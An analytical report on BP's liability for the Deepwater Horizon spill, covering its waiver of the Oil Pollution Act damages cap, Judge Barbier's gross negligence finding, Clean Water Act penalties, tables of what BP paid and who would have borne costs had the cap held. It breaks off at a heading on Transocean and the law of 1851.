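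Political pressure is the best documented of the likely reasons BP waived the cap. Mason, in *BP Agrees To $20 Billion Spill Fund, Cuts Dividend*, reported for Reuters that BP had agreed to the fund "under intense pressure" from Obama. The Menendez bill to raise the limit retroactively was before Congress, so BP could not be sure that the $75 million limit would survive. After the October filing, Herman told Fox News that the waiver brought BP no legal benefit but that equivocating would have been a public relations and political disaster. Still, Hayward had made his first pledge on 30 April, before the bill, the cabinet secretaries' letter or the White House meeting. Pressure from Washington therefore better explains how that loose promise became binding than why he made it.

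The fall in BP's share price probably mattered too. By early July the shares had lost more than half their value since the rig sank, and rating agencies had downgraded the company's credit, according to SBS's *BP spill costs over US$3b*. Mason linked the fall to uncertainty about the cost of the spill. BP's chairman, Carl-Henric Svanberg, said the June agreement would bring "greater clarity to BP and its shareholders" and welcomed the administration's assurance that it did not want to undermine the company's finances. Obama said publicly that it was in everyone's interest for BP to remain strong. A long court battle over the cap would have put that goodwill at risk. But the agreement set no upper limit on what BP would pay, and the shares were still down more than half nearly three weeks later, so any clarity it brought was limited.

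There is less evidence that BP was protecting its access to American oil. In the June 2010 FindLaw commentary, Tobias pointed out that the government might reject BP's future lease applications or cancel its existing leases. That was a real incentive for a company with a large business in the Gulf. But BP did not mention leases in its June announcement or its October filing, and Tobias was describing the government's leverage, not reporting a threat.

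The last reason is that BP's lawyers may well have concluded that a court would find a breach of federal safety rules and lift the cap anyway. The later litigation suggests that BP would probably have lost, but it also shows that the company had an argument for keeping the cap.

In 2012 the federal government asked Barbier to rule that breaches of two federal regulations had removed the cap. One of them required a company's casing and cementing to prevent fluids from escaping through the well into the sea. Barbier refused, reasoning that this rule amounted to a ban on oil spills and that relying on it would let the government avoid proving that a breach had caused the spill. In 2014, after hearing weeks of evidence about cementing, he changed his mind. He held that a breach of this rule could lift the cap and that the cementing failure at Macondo had been a proximate cause of the accident.

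On this reading, the cap gives a company very little protection after a blowout. If oil gets past the cement and up the well into the sea, the company has broken the rule, and the cement's failure will usually be among the causes of the spill. The cap might still help after another kind of accident, such as a leak from a platform's storage tank. However, this is only one trial judge's reading, and he had taken the opposite view two years earlier.

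Defending the cap would also have meant arguing in public, soon after the spill, that nobody working for BP had broken a safety rule. BP wanted to avoid early findings on that subject. Even after waiving the cap, it opposed the government's 2012 request because it did not want to enter the trial "unfairly tainted with regulatory violations". The same facts would bear on the Clean Water Act penalty and on punitive damages. Ervin Gonzalez, another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, thought BP had denied gross negligence in the waiver with punitive damages in mind. Waiving the cap therefore let BP drop an argument it would probably lose and continue denying gross negligence, which could save it billions of dollars.

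The behaviour of the other companies helps to separate these explanations. When BP filed its waiver, Transocean, Anadarko and MOEX had not waived their own limits. Anadarko and MOEX held shares in the same lease, and a breach by BP or its contractors threatened their caps as well. But the public and the President blamed BP rather than its partners, which suggests that BP's exposed position influenced its decision more than the legal odds did. The comparison is imperfect because BP had promised to pay claimants first, so its partners lost little by holding back. Van Hende and Wawryk report that Anadarko eventually agreed to pay BP $4 billion, and MOEX's parent group nearly $1.1 billion, towards the private claims.

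### The finding of gross negligence

Barbier tried the question of fault without a jury over 29 days in early 2013. His decision, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014), rested largely on what happened during about an hour on the evening of 20 April 2010.

The crew was preparing to seal the well and leave it until another rig could come to produce the oil. Heavy drilling mud was holding the oil and gas down, and before replacing it with much lighter seawater, the crew had to know that the cement at the bottom of the well would hold. They checked by reducing the pressure inside the well and watching for signs that oil or gas was getting in. This is called a negative pressure test, and a contradictory result counts as a failure.

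The pressure readings were contradictory, but Don Vidrine, BP's senior representative on the rig that evening, declared the test a success and told the crew to go ahead. He later told investigators that the results had looked "squirrely". About an hour after the test, Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, told Vidrine by telephone that the test could not count as a success with those readings. Their call ended at 9:02 p.m., about 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed meant to shut the well in an emergency. At 9:08 the crew stopped pumping for an unrelated check. Vidrine could have ordered a new pressure test then, but at 9:14 he told the crew to resume. Hafle could see data from the well on his computer but did not follow up. The first explosion came at 9:49.

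BP and the government disagreed about what gross negligence means. The government defined it as an extreme departure from the care the circumstances require. BP argued that it meant recklessness, or going ahead despite knowing facts that would alert a reasonable person to a high risk. Barbier preferred the government's definition but found that Vidrine and Hafle's conduct met BP's as well. Repeating the test would have cost very little compared with the harm a blowout could do, and both men knew that the well had been troublesome and that there were reasons to doubt the cement.

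Barbier also found that, even if the mistake over the pressure test alone was not enough, a series of careless acts by BP added up to gross negligence. They included drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin, skipping a survey that would have checked the cement, and pumping leftover material into the well as a "spacer" between the mud and the seawater. He called these three decisions profit-driven. The leftover material had also caused a false reading during the pressure test.

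BP argued that it should not face the higher penalty for two employees' misjudgment of a test unless it had authorised or approved their conduct. Barbier rejected this argument. Before 1990, the government had to show that the misconduct was within the "privity and knowledge" of the owner or operator, which in a company meant someone sufficiently senior. Congress removed that requirement when it passed the Oil Pollution Act.

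Barbier assigned 67% of the fault for the blowout to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. Transocean's crew had also misread the test, been slow to shut the well and failed to maintain the blowout preventer properly. He considered this ordinary negligence, partly because BP had contributed to most of these failures and partly because the crew had only minutes to react to an emergency BP had created. He described Halliburton's conduct over its unstable cement as egregious, but found that the oil had come up because the cement was in the wrong place, not because it was unstable. Halliburton's 3% was therefore for failing to notice warning signs in the well.

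These percentages understate BP's share of the cost. Because neither contractor had been grossly negligent, Barbier upheld the contract clauses in which BP had agreed to cover some of their liabilities. Transocean, for example, owed the government removal costs as an operator of the well, but its contract required BP to pay them.

The 2014 decision had almost no effect on BP's cap. Barbier called the question "perhaps moot" because BP had already waived the cap, and his ruling on the cap relied on the cementing regulation. Gross negligence would presumably have lifted the cap too, since Congress used the same phrase in the Oil Pollution Act and the Clean Water Act.

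### What the finding did to the fine

The Clean Water Act penalty has its own ceiling, equal to the number of barrels spilled multiplied by a maximum rate. In 1990 Congress set that rate at $1,000 a barrel for an ordinary spill and $3,000 for one that results from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. By the time of the blowout, the Environmental Protection Agency had raised the rates for inflation to $1,100 and $4,300.

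BP argued that the agency had no power to do this and that the higher rate was still $3,000. The Coast Guard had published a third figure, $4,000, but both sides agreed that it had miscalculated. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order [As to the Maximum CWA Per-Barrel Civil Penalty]* (2015), Barbier set the maximum at $4,300 for BP and $1,100 for Anadarko, which had not been running the well and was not at fault.

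Counting the barrels was harder, because there was no meter on the well. In one method, experts on both sides multiplied the amount of oil connected to the well by the fall in reservoir pressure and by the compressibility of the rock and fluids, which determines how much oil a given fall in pressure pushes out. BP's expert put the compressibility of the rock at about half the government's figure. The government replied that BP had relied on the higher figure during the spill, and that the laboratory had tested only three samples, from the stronger pieces of rock. The government concluded that 5 million barrels had left the reservoir, while BP's figure was 3.26 million.

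Barbier found that each side had exposed real weaknesses in the other's evidence and decided on 4 million. From this he subtracted 810,000 barrels that ships had collected before the oil touched the sea. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015), he gave the result as 3.19 million barrels, or about 134 million gallons. The largest fine that he could impose on BP was therefore

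3.19 million × $4,300 = $13.7 billion.

Without gross negligence it would have been

3.19 million × $1,100 = $3.5 billion.

The finding therefore raised BP's maximum fine by $10.2 billion. The other disputes were also worth a great deal of money, as the maximum under each side's figures shows:

| Barrels that count towards the fine | At $1,100 | At $3,000 | At $4,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 million (BP's estimate) | $2.7 billion | $7.4 billion | $10.5 billion |
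| 3.19 million (Barbier's finding) | $3.5 billion | $9.6 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 4.19 million (the government's estimate) | $4.6 billion | $12.6 billion | $18.0 billion |

Barbier never had to choose a figure below the maximum, because BP settled in October 2015. The Clean Water Act would have required him to weigh, among other things, the seriousness of the spill, BP's culpability, its efforts to limit the damage, its other penalties and the effect of the fine on the company. Some of these factors might have helped BP, since he had found no gross negligence in its preparations for stopping a spill and nothing unreasonable in its attempts to cap the well. The settlement included a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion, a record according to *Deepwater Horizon*, the EPA's page on the case.

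BP's $5.5 billion penalty was 40% of the maximum, or about $1,724 a barrel. It was also $2 billion more than Barbier could have imposed at the ordinary rate, so at least that much of it depended on the finding of gross negligence. The true effect was probably larger, because a company facing a maximum of $3.5 billion would not normally agree to pay all of it. Anadarko faced that same maximum, as Montgomery McCracken's *Deepwater Horizon* explains, and Barbier fined it $159.5 million, or $50 a barrel. Even this fine, on a company he had not found negligent, was more than twice the $75 million cap on damages.

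### Claims outside the Oil Pollution Act

The cap did not apply to claims brought under another body of law. The most important alternative was general maritime law, which judges have developed over centuries for wrongs committed on navigable waters. Barbier used it to divide the fault among the three companies. It covers injuries and deaths and, unlike the Oil Pollution Act, allows punitive damages for reckless conduct.

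Barbier thought BP deserved to pay punitive damages. He had found its employees reckless, and they had made their mistake at a critical moment in the company's core work. But the federal appeals court above him, the Fifth Circuit, had held in an earlier case about a crew boat that an employer does not owe punitive damages merely because its employees were reckless on the job. The misconduct must come from company policy, or a senior official with policymaking power must have taken part in it or approved it. Vidrine and Hafle had no such power. Barbier made it fairly plain that he disagreed with the result, remarking that the oil and gas would presumably have behaved no differently if an executive had misread the test. He added that BP would be liable for punitive damages under the rules of the First and Ninth Circuits, which cover other parts of the country.

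The two men's conduct counted against BP for the fine but not for punitive damages, because Congress had removed the requirement of senior involvement from the Clean Water Act, while the Fifth Circuit had kept a similar requirement in maritime law.

Even under a more generous rule, few of the people who lost money could have collected punitive damages. The maritime doctrine of *Robins Dry Dock*, named after a 1927 Supreme Court case, generally bars claims for financial loss by people who suffered no physical injury or property damage. Commercial fishermen are an exception, so a fisherman kept out of oiled waters could sue under maritime law, but a hotel owner with cancelled bookings and no oil on the property could not.

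The Oil Pollution Act leaves state law in place, so state-law claims looked like another way around the cap. Van Hende and Wawryk note that claimants sued under the laws of all five Gulf states. BP and Transocean argued that federal law displaced these claims. Louisiana's lawyers answered that the companies had misunderstood the purpose of the Clean Water Act, according to Courthouse News.

The companies largely won. In August 2011 Barbier dismissed the state-law claims of private plaintiffs who had lost money or property, because he held that maritime law displaced state law for a spill that began on the high seas. In February 2014 the Fifth Circuit stopped a group of Louisiana parishes from collecting penalties under the state's wildlife law. It reasoned that only the law of the place where pollution starts can regulate the polluter, and Macondo lay in federal waters, outside any state.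 The freedom Congress had left to the states therefore mattered much less for an offshore well than for a refinery or pipeline on land.

This left the hotel owner with the Oil Pollution Act, the only law that plainly covered lost bookings, but also the one with the cap. If BP had not waived the cap and a court had upheld it, claimants like the hotel owner would have had to seek payment from the Fund, up to its limit for a single spill.

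## What did BP pay, and how much of it could the cap have touched?

In January 2018, Bousso's *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion* put the cost of the spill to BP at about $65 billion. If the $75 million cap had held, it could have spared BP roughly $33 billion to $45 billion. BP would still have paid about $24 billion for clean-up, penalties and other items that the cap did not cover. These figures are estimates, because BP's accounts do not sort costs by Oil Pollution Act category.

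### Counting each payment once

The $20 billion fund that BP promised at the White House was for paying claims, so adding it to the claims would count the same money twice. According to BP's *Annual Report and Form 20-F 2016*, the company finished paying into the fund in 2012, a year early. The cash ran out in the first half of 2016, and BP then paid the remaining claims directly.

BP first paid private claimants about $400 million directly. In August 2010, Kenneth Feinberg's Gulf Coast Claims Facility took over, and it paid $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 claimants before it closed in March 2012, according to the Department of Justice. A transitional scheme then paid about $405 million on nearly 16,000 claims, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. A programme supervised by that court opened in June 2012 to carry out BP's settlement with private claimants.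 By January 2013 it had paid $1 billion on new claims, not counting money for claims inherited from Feinberg, according to Claims Journal (2013).

BP's 2015 settlement with the federal government, the five Gulf states and local governments also has two totals. Arnold & Porter (2015), the law firm that negotiated for BP, valued it at up to $18.7 billion. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Consent Decree with BP for the Deepwater Horizon/Macondo Well Oil Spill* gives $20.8 billion. The higher figure includes $1 billion that BP had already promised for early restoration, $600 million for assessment costs and various federal claims, and some interest. BP's spokesman told The Washington Times (2015) that the October filing did not reflect "any new money" beyond the deal announced in July.

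| Item | Date | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response and clean-up | From April 2010 | $14.3 billion | Removal costs |
| Claims paid by Feinberg's facility | 2010 to March 2012 | $6.2 billion | Mostly damages |
| Claims paid during the transition | March to June 2012 | $405 million | Mostly damages |
| 2012 private settlement, other private claims, legal and administrative costs | Mostly from 2012 | About $24.5 billion | Mostly damages |
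| Criminal plea | November 2012 | $4 billion | Penalty |
| Penalty for misleading investors | November 2012 | $525 million | Penalty |
| Clean Water Act penalty | October 2015 | $5.5 billion | Penalty |
| Harm to natural resources, including early restoration | October 2015 | $8.1 billion | Damages |
| Natural resource harm discovered later, and adjustments to restoration work | October 2015 | Up to $700 million | Damages |
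| Assessment of harm to natural resources | October 2015 | $350 million | Damages |
| Economic claims of the five states | October 2015 | $4.9 billion | Damages |
| Economic claims of local governments | 2015 | Up to $1 billion | Damages |
| Federal response costs, lost royalties and a fraud investigation | October 2015 | $250 million | Mixed |
| Shareholders' class action | June 2016 | $175 million | Outside the Act |

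The $24.5 billion for private claims is what remains after subtracting the other items. BP reported $39.1 billion for all litigation and claims to the end of 2016. That total evidently includes the criminal plea, which BP recorded at $3.85 billion, and the two securities cases. About $22 billion remains after subtracting the plea, the securities cases, the $5.9 billion for state and local governments, and the $6.6 billion that Feinberg's facility and the transitional scheme paid. This remainder includes BP's own early payments to claimants. BP's total cost then rose by about another $2.4 billion by January 2018, mainly because of private claims.

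The table adds up to about $71 billion. Most of the difference from BP's $65 billion is the $5.7 billion that other companies paid BP towards its costs. The rest is largely due to accounting. For example, BP will pay the $5.5 billion Clean Water Act penalty over 15 years, so it recorded a cost of only $4.1 billion, the estimated value of those future payments at the time.

A cap on oil-spill damages would not have affected the criminal case against BP or the securities case. The criminal case covered the eleven deaths as well as the oil. The Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter* lists eleven counts of manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress among the charges. BP admitted that an executive had manipulated estimates of how much oil was escaping. The company had publicly estimated 5,000 barrels a day, while government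 and independent scientists later put the flow at more than 60,000. The SEC (2012), which regulates US securities markets, imposed the $525 million penalty for giving investors the same low figure.

### How much the cap could have saved

The next table uses the values in BP's accounts for all three groups so that they can be compared on the same basis. It starts from the cumulative costs at the end of 2016, before subtracting other companies' contributions, and treats the $2.4 billion that BP added by January 2018 as private claims.

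| Group | What it contains | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages the cap could have limited | Private, state and local claims; harm to natural resources | Up to $45.5 billion | 65% |
| Removal costs | Response and clean-up | $14.3 billion | 20% |
| Penalties and other costs outside the cap | Clean Water Act penalty, criminal plea, securities cases, other costs | $10 billion | 14% |

The three groups total about $69.8 billion. Other companies' contributions, less about $1 billion in finance costs, bring that down to BP's $65 billion.

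If every dollar in the first group counted as damages under the Act and the cap had applied, BP would have owed $75 million and saved about $45.4 billion. That savings estimate is too high for three reasons.

The cap would also have limited the liability of BP's partners for damages, so BP would have recovered less from them. At most, it would have lost all $5.7 billion of their contributions, reducing its saving to $39.7 billion. But some of that money probably went towards clean-up, so the reduction may be smaller.

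The private claims also include costs that are not damages under the Act, such as BP's legal fees, claims administration and payments for medical claims. Fishermen could have sued under maritime law whether or not the cap applied.

BP also chose to pay some claims it did not legally owe. Ramseur noted in 2011 that BP had paid claims outside the Act's list of damages and claims above the cap.

BP's accounts don't show how much these last two points are worth. If they made up a fifth of the roughly $31 billion for private claims, the saving would fall by another $6.2 billion, to about $33.5 billion. The fifth is only an assumption, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the broad result that damages were the largest part of the bill and the cap would have eliminated nearly all of them.

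The costs that the cap could not have limited are more certain. Clean-up, penalties and other costs came to about $24.3 billion, or 324 times the $75 million cap. Even a cap that worked exactly as the oil industry wanted would have left BP with one of the largest bills any company has faced for an accident. The clean-up alone could have bankrupted a smaller company.

Some of the penalty money also funds the same kind of work as damages. About $2.4 billion of the criminal plea goes to restoring Gulf habitats. The RESTORE Act of 2012 directs 80% of the Clean Water Act penalty, or $4.4 billion, to restoration and economic projects in the five Gulf states. If BP had kept the cap and paid the same penalties, the region would still have received about $6.8 billion from these two sources. But a hotel or fishing business could not have relied on that money to replace its lost income.

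### How the estimate grew

In early 2011 BP expected the spill to cost about $41 billion, not counting costs it thought it could not estimate reliably. By early 2018 its estimate had risen to about $65 billion.

| Date | Cumulative cost before tax | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | $40.9 billion | First full estimate |
| End of 2011 | $37.2 billion | Contributions from other companies |
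| End of 2012 | $42.2 billion | Criminal plea |
| End of 2014 | $43.5 billion | Claims and legal costs |
| End of 2015 | $55.5 billion | Settlement with governments, more private claims |
| July 2016 | $61.6 billion | Estimate of the remaining private claims |
| End of 2016 | $62.6 billion | Further costs, mainly for claims |
| January 2018 | About $65 billion | Late private claims |

The first two figures come from BP's *Annual Financial Report*, which recorded a $40.9 billion charge in 2010 and a $3.7 billion credit in 2011. The criminal plea accounts for most of the next increase. BP (2012) said it would add about $3.85 billion to the existing charge of $38.1 billion.

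The $12 billion jump in 2015 came largely from the settlement with governments. Until then, BP had assumed a fairly favourable outcome on the Clean Water Act penalty. At the start of 2015, its accounts still included $3.51 billion for the penalty, the amount due on 3.19 million barrels at the ordinary rate of $1,100 a barrel. Judge Barbier had found BP grossly negligent four months earlier, but BP was contesting the finding.

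In July 2016 BP (2016) announced that it could now estimate all its remaining material liabilities, and put the total cost of the spill at $61.6 billion before tax, or $44.0 billion after tax. But it had underestimated the private claims, and eighteen months later it disclosed that those resolved in the preceding months had cost about seven times what it expected. It took another charge of $1.7 billion after tax. Bousso reported that hundreds of the nearly 400,000 claims were still open, and quoted an analyst who warned that the last ones were likely to be among the largest and most complicated.

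### A settlement with no overall ceiling

BP reached the private settlement in March 2012 with the Plaintiffs' Steering Committee, a group of lawyers representing people and businesses with claims. The court postponed the trial on fault, which had been about to start. BP had already given up the $75 million legal cap, and the settlement set no new limit on total payments for economic losses, apart from a fixed fund for the fishing industry. BP would pay every eligible claim according to a formula, however many there were. It estimated at the time that the settlement would cost $7.8 billion.

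For a business, the formula compared profits in some months after the spill in 2010 with profits in the same months of earlier years. The claimant could choose the months, within the settlement's rules. The programme then added an allowance for expected growth and, for many claimants, multiplied the result to compensate for risks such as future losses. Businesses in some areas and industries did not have to prove that the spill had caused their losses. Many others could meet this requirement by showing a particular pattern in their revenue, such as a fall after the spill followed by a recovery in 2011.

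A formula like this is quick and predictable. A restaurant near the beach does not need an economist to show how many diners stayed away because of oil rather than the weak economy. But a business can also collect under the formula when its revenue fell for another reason, and BP spent years arguing in court that this was happening on a large scale.

BP's first objection concerned the timing of revenue and expenses. Suppose a builder records money only when it changes hands, and does one job each autumn, spending $300,000 and charging $500,000. In 2009 the customer pays at once, so the builder records a profit of $200,000 for the autumn. The customer for the 2010 job doesn't pay until January 2011, so the builder records a loss of $300,000 for that autumn. The formula would count this as a $500,000 fall in profits, although the builder did the same work for the same price.

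BP told the courts that the claims administrator was paying for "fictitious" losses of this sort and should match revenue with the expenses incurred to earn it. Barbier at first upheld the administrator's approach. In October 2013 the Fifth Circuit told him to reconsider, and in May 2014 the programme adopted a new policy on matching. The policy included special rules for construction, farming, education and professional services, where payments often arrive long after the work.

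BP's second objection was that some claimants had lost money for reasons unrelated to the spill. It wanted each business to show that the spill had caused its losses. The claimants' lawyers replied that BP had agreed to use the formula instead of individual proof, and had defended that arrangement when it asked Barbier to approve the settlement. In March 2014 the Fifth Circuit held BP to its agreement. Claimants had to state on their claim forms, under penalty of perjury, that the spill had caused their losses, but the programme did not have to demand separate evidence. In December 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear BP's appeal.

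BP had the better argument on accounting, since a change in the date of a payment is not a loss. Its argument on causation was weaker, because a formula that replaced individual proof was bound to include some unaffected businesses, and BP had accepted that risk to settle a vast number of claims without trials.

The disputes also delayed BP's estimates. The deadline for business claims passed on 8 June 2015, but BP's results for that year still excluded most of those that the programme had not yet decided or paid. BP put the settlement's cost at $12.4 billion without them. It warned that the final cost was likely to be significantly higher, because the programme had decided too few claims under the new policy to show how many would succeed or for how much.

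BP's total rose by about $9.5 billion between the end of 2015 and January 2018, mostly because of private claims. Some of these claims came from people and businesses that had opted out of the settlement or been excluded from it. In February 2016 the court estimated that this group included more than 85,000 valid plaintiffs, and BP settled with many of them separately. The 2012 formula was also an important cause of the later increases, but BP's accounts do not separate its effect from that of those settlements.

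### Who bore the cost

BP's July 2016 figures imply that its shareholders bore about two-thirds of the cost, taxpayers about a quarter and other companies the rest. The gross cost before tax was $67.3 billion, after adding back the $5.7 billion that other companies contributed. Those contributions covered about 8% of the total, lower tax bills covered $17.6 billion, or 26%, and the remaining $44.0 billion fell on BP after tax.

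The partners paid much less than their shares in the well would suggest. Anadarko and MOEX together owned 35% of it, which would have made their share of the $67.3 billion total about $23.6 billion. They settled with BP for roughly $5.1 billion in 2011, when the expected total was much lower and BP still faced a trial over its conduct. BP also received money that year from Cameron, which made the blowout preventer, and Weatherford, which supplied equipment for the well. The settlements gave BP early certainty but left it to pay nearly all the later increases.

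These companies' own fines added about $1.65 billion to the cost of the spill, separate from what BP paid. The EPA lists a $1 billion civil settlement and a $400 million criminal plea by Transocean, a $90 million settlement by MOEX and a $159.5 million penalty against Anadarko.

BP saved tax because US companies can generally deduct compensation and cleanup costs from their taxable profits. The federal corporate tax rate was 35% until the end of 2017, so a deductible payment of $100 could reduce BP's tax by $35 and cost the company $65. Federal law does not allow companies to deduct fines. The 2015 settlement expressly bars BP from deducting any of the $5.5 billion civil penalty, but the Justice Department's summary mentions no such bar on the other $15.3 billion.

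A dollar of penalty therefore cost BP more than a dollar of damages did. At a 35% tax rate, the cap might have saved BP $33 billion to $45 billion before tax but only about $21 billion to $29 billion after tax, assuming BP could have deducted the full amount. The Treasury would have collected most of the difference in extra tax.

BP sold assets to help pay for the spill, and in July 2016 its chief financial officer, Brian Gilvary, said it would continue to do so. The sales raised cash but did not shift the cost to anyone else, because BP's shareholders had owned the assets. In 2016 sales raised $2.6 billion, less than the $6.9 billion after tax that BP paid for the spill that year. BP's ordinary business generated $17.6 billion in cash that year before those payments, enough to cover the gap and leave money for investment and dividends.

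It also helped that BP could spread its payments over 16 years under the federal settlement and 18 years for the states. To protect the governments against a default, BP's parent company in London and its main American holding company guaranteed the federal payments. Without those guarantees, the governments would have depended on the subsidiary that held the lease. If the London parent becomes insolvent, the governments can demand all the remaining money at once.

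BP still owed $7.26 billion at the end of 2025, more than 15 years after the blowout, according to its 2025 results. It paid $1.14 billion that year, almost all of it in the second quarter under the agreements with the federal government and the states. The balance fell by only about $0.7 billion, mainly because BP records these debts at a discounted value, which rises as the payment dates approach. BP expected to pay about $1.6 billion in 2026 and expected the remaining costs to reduce its future tax bills by $1.1 billion.

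### Why the total is not a measure of harm

BP paid $65 billion, but the spill did not necessarily do $65 billion of harm. The fines depended on BP's conduct, the number of barrels spilled and what the government could negotiate. The two securities cases concerned what BP told investors, and the tens of millions of dollars paid to some experts and lawyers would have brought no relief to anyone on the coast.

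Even the payments for losses are an uncertain measure of the losses the spill caused. Feinberg's staff handled more than a million claims in a year and a half, under pressure to pay quickly. An independent audit led to $64 million in further payments to people who had received too little. It also found overpayments, but nobody tried to calculate the total or recover the money, Courthouse News reported. Payments under the disputed 2012 formula leave the same uncertainty on a much larger scale, because nobody checked every business claim against what would have happened without the spill.

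Some harm led to little or no payment. The Oil Pollution Act does not compensate people for distress, and some people who lost income could not document it or never filed a claim. The money paid to the families of the eleven men who died is a poor measure of their loss. Adding up payments from different years also obscures their value, because a dollar paid in 2031 is worth less than one paid in 2010.

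Harm to wildlife and habitats is harder still to value, because much of what the oil damaged has no market price. The Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* describes oil on at least 400 square miles of the sea floor and more than 1,300 miles of shoreline. The $8.1 billion for natural resources is a negotiated sum for restoration projects. The governments also secured up to $700 million to address conditions unknown in 2015 and to adapt earlier projects. Because the settlement resolved all their claims for natural resources, BP would not necessarily owe more if scientists later found more damage than that money could repair.

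## Who pays when the cap holds, or when the spiller has no money?

BP was unusual among spillers because it waived its cap and could afford the whole bill. When a company keeps its cap, the Fund covers losses above it, up to the Fund's own ceiling for each spill, and the people who suffered the losses bear the rest. Those people also go unpaid if the company is liable for all the losses but has no money. Both problems have arisen in US waters on a smaller scale than Macondo.

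### Ordinary spills

Oil spills from vessels regularly cost more than the vessel's liability limit. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act Liability Limits in 2019* (2020), a report to Congress, lists 80 such spills since 1990. Clean-up and damages for these spills cost about $2.2 billion, of which about $1.5 billion, or 68%, was above the limits.

Only 13 of the 80 vessels were tankers or tank barges. Half were cargo ships or other self-propelled vessels, and another third were fishing boats. Their liability limits are low because the limits depend on tonnage. In 2019 the limit for a vessel that was not a tanker was $1,100 per gross ton or $939,800, whichever was greater. The owner of a 300-ton fishing boat would have owed at most $939,800, about a third of the average cost of a fishing-boat spill on the list, which was about $2.8 million. The Fund could have had to pay the rest.

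The Fund has paid out much less than its exposure, which is the most that the limits could cost it. One reason is that an owner who broke a safety rule may have no limit to claim. By May 2019, when the exposure stood at $1.5 billion, the Fund had paid $452 million in claims connected with spills above the limits, some of it to shipowners who had spent more than they owed and the rest to other claimants. Claims for another $429 million were awaiting a decision. These figures exclude what federal agencies drew from the Fund for their own clean-up work.

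The Fund can afford this. Its exposure averaged about $52 million a year over 28 years, although its share of the cost of these spills rose to 86% after 2010. In effect, a tax on oil insures shipowners, most of whom are not in the oil business, against part of the cost of their accidents.

Only one incident at an offshore well or platform, Deepwater Horizon, is known to have exceeded the damages limit, which had risen to $137.7 million by 2018. Apart from that spill and a long-running leak at a site owned by Taylor Energy, the U.S. Coast Guard counted 56 offshore incidents with clean-up costs or damages since 1990. The most expensive of these cost $19.5 million in 2019 dollars, including clean-up, so the cap did not reduce the company's liability in any of them. The offshore cap therefore matters only in a catastrophe, when the Fund is least able to cover what the company does not pay.

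Onshore pipelines have a single limit covering both clean-up and damages. It was $350 million in 2010, when an Enbridge pipeline broke in Michigan and released diluted bitumen, a heavy oil that can sink in water and is expensive to remove. Enbridge had reported costs of $1.2 billion by September 2017. If all of that had counted under the Oil Pollution Act and the limit had held, the Fund could have had to pay $850 million, close to its ceiling for one spill. The Coast Guard could not say how much did count. TC Energy estimated the cost of its smaller Keystone pipeline spill in Kansas in December 2022 at about $480 million, below the onshore limit of $634 million that had applied in early 2019.

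### If BP had refused to pay

In 2011 Ramseur suggested that Congress consider what would have happened if BP had refused to finance the response or set up a claims process. He did not work out the figures, but they can be estimated from BP's later accounts.

A company that disobeys a federal clean-up order without good reason loses its cap, so if BP had refused to clean up, it would have been liable for all the damages as well. But the government would have had to do the work first and recover the money later. By early February 2011, BP put its response costs at over $10 billion, or roughly $35 million a day since the blowout. At that rate the Fund would have reached its $1 billion ceiling in about a month, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf. Federal agencies would then have needed more money from Congress.

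A more calculating company would have paid for the clean-up and only $75 million in damages. The table shows who would have paid what if the courts had upheld the cap. As in Ramseur, BP is the only responsible party. The last column replaces BP with a company that has only $150 million, the most that federal rules required an offshore operator to prove it could pay.

| | BP as it acted | BP relying on the cap | Company with $150 million |
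|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up paid by the company | $14.3 billion | $14.3 billion | $150 million |
| Damages paid by the company | Up to $45.5 billion | $75 million | Nothing |
| Penalties and other costs paid by the company | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Paid by the Fund | Little, after BP's repayments | Up to $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Clean-up left to taxpayers | None | None | About $13.2 billion |
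| Damages left unpaid | None of the $45.5 billion | About $44.4 billion | About $45.5 billion |

If BP had relied on the cap, victims would have received at most $1.075 billion from BP and the Fund together, or about 2.4 cents for each dollar that BP actually paid. They might have received less, because the $690 million that the Fund had spent or committed by November 2010 counted towards its ceiling. That would have left only $310 million for claims and reduced the payout to less than one cent on the dollar. Even if a fifth of the private claims were not damages under the Act, about $38 billion of damages would have gone unpaid.

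About $14.5 billion of the $45.5 billion covered state and local governments' economic losses and harm to natural resources. Taxpayers would therefore have suffered even if Congress had approved no relief, because their governments would have had to absorb the lost revenue and either pay to restore the coast or leave it damaged. Part of BP's fines would still have gone to restoration.

Ramseur mentioned two other ways to help people with losses above the Fund's ceiling. One was state law, which the courts later largely ruled out for Macondo. The other was a presidential emergency declaration, which would have released disaster aid. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the President twice refused Alaska's request for such a declaration because it might have weakened the government's case against Exxon.

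Congress could also have raised the oil tax. A 2010 Senate bill would have increased it from 8 to 78 cents a barrel, to bring in $31.4 billion over ten years. At that pace, the Fund would have needed about 14 years to collect the missing $44.4 billion.

BP would probably have lost the cap in the end, but Judge Barbier's ruling on the cement came more than four years after the blowout. Many fishing businesses and hotels could not have waited that long to be paid. By February 2011, Kenneth Feinberg's claims facility had paid more than 255,000 claims with BP's money. The office that manages the Fund had received about 500 claims by that January and had rejected all 200 it had decided. If BP had refused to pay, that small office would have faced hundreds of thousands of claims with at most $1 billion to pay them.

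If the $150 million company had caused the spill, there would have been no one to pay even for the clean-up. Congress would have been under great pressure to use public money for the losses that the company and its insurers did not cover. Abolishing the cap would not have helped, because the company would not have had the money to pay a judgment. As Ramseur pointed out, such a company could meet every financial responsibility requirement and still go bankrupt after paying a tiny part of the bill.

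An operator that couldn't pay would have been less of a problem if its partners were rich. The leaseholders were jointly liable, so the government could have demanded the full cost of the clean-up from Anadarko or MOEX. Anadarko could pay BP $4 billion in cash in 2011, but the clean-up cost more than three times that.

### Transocean and the law of 1851

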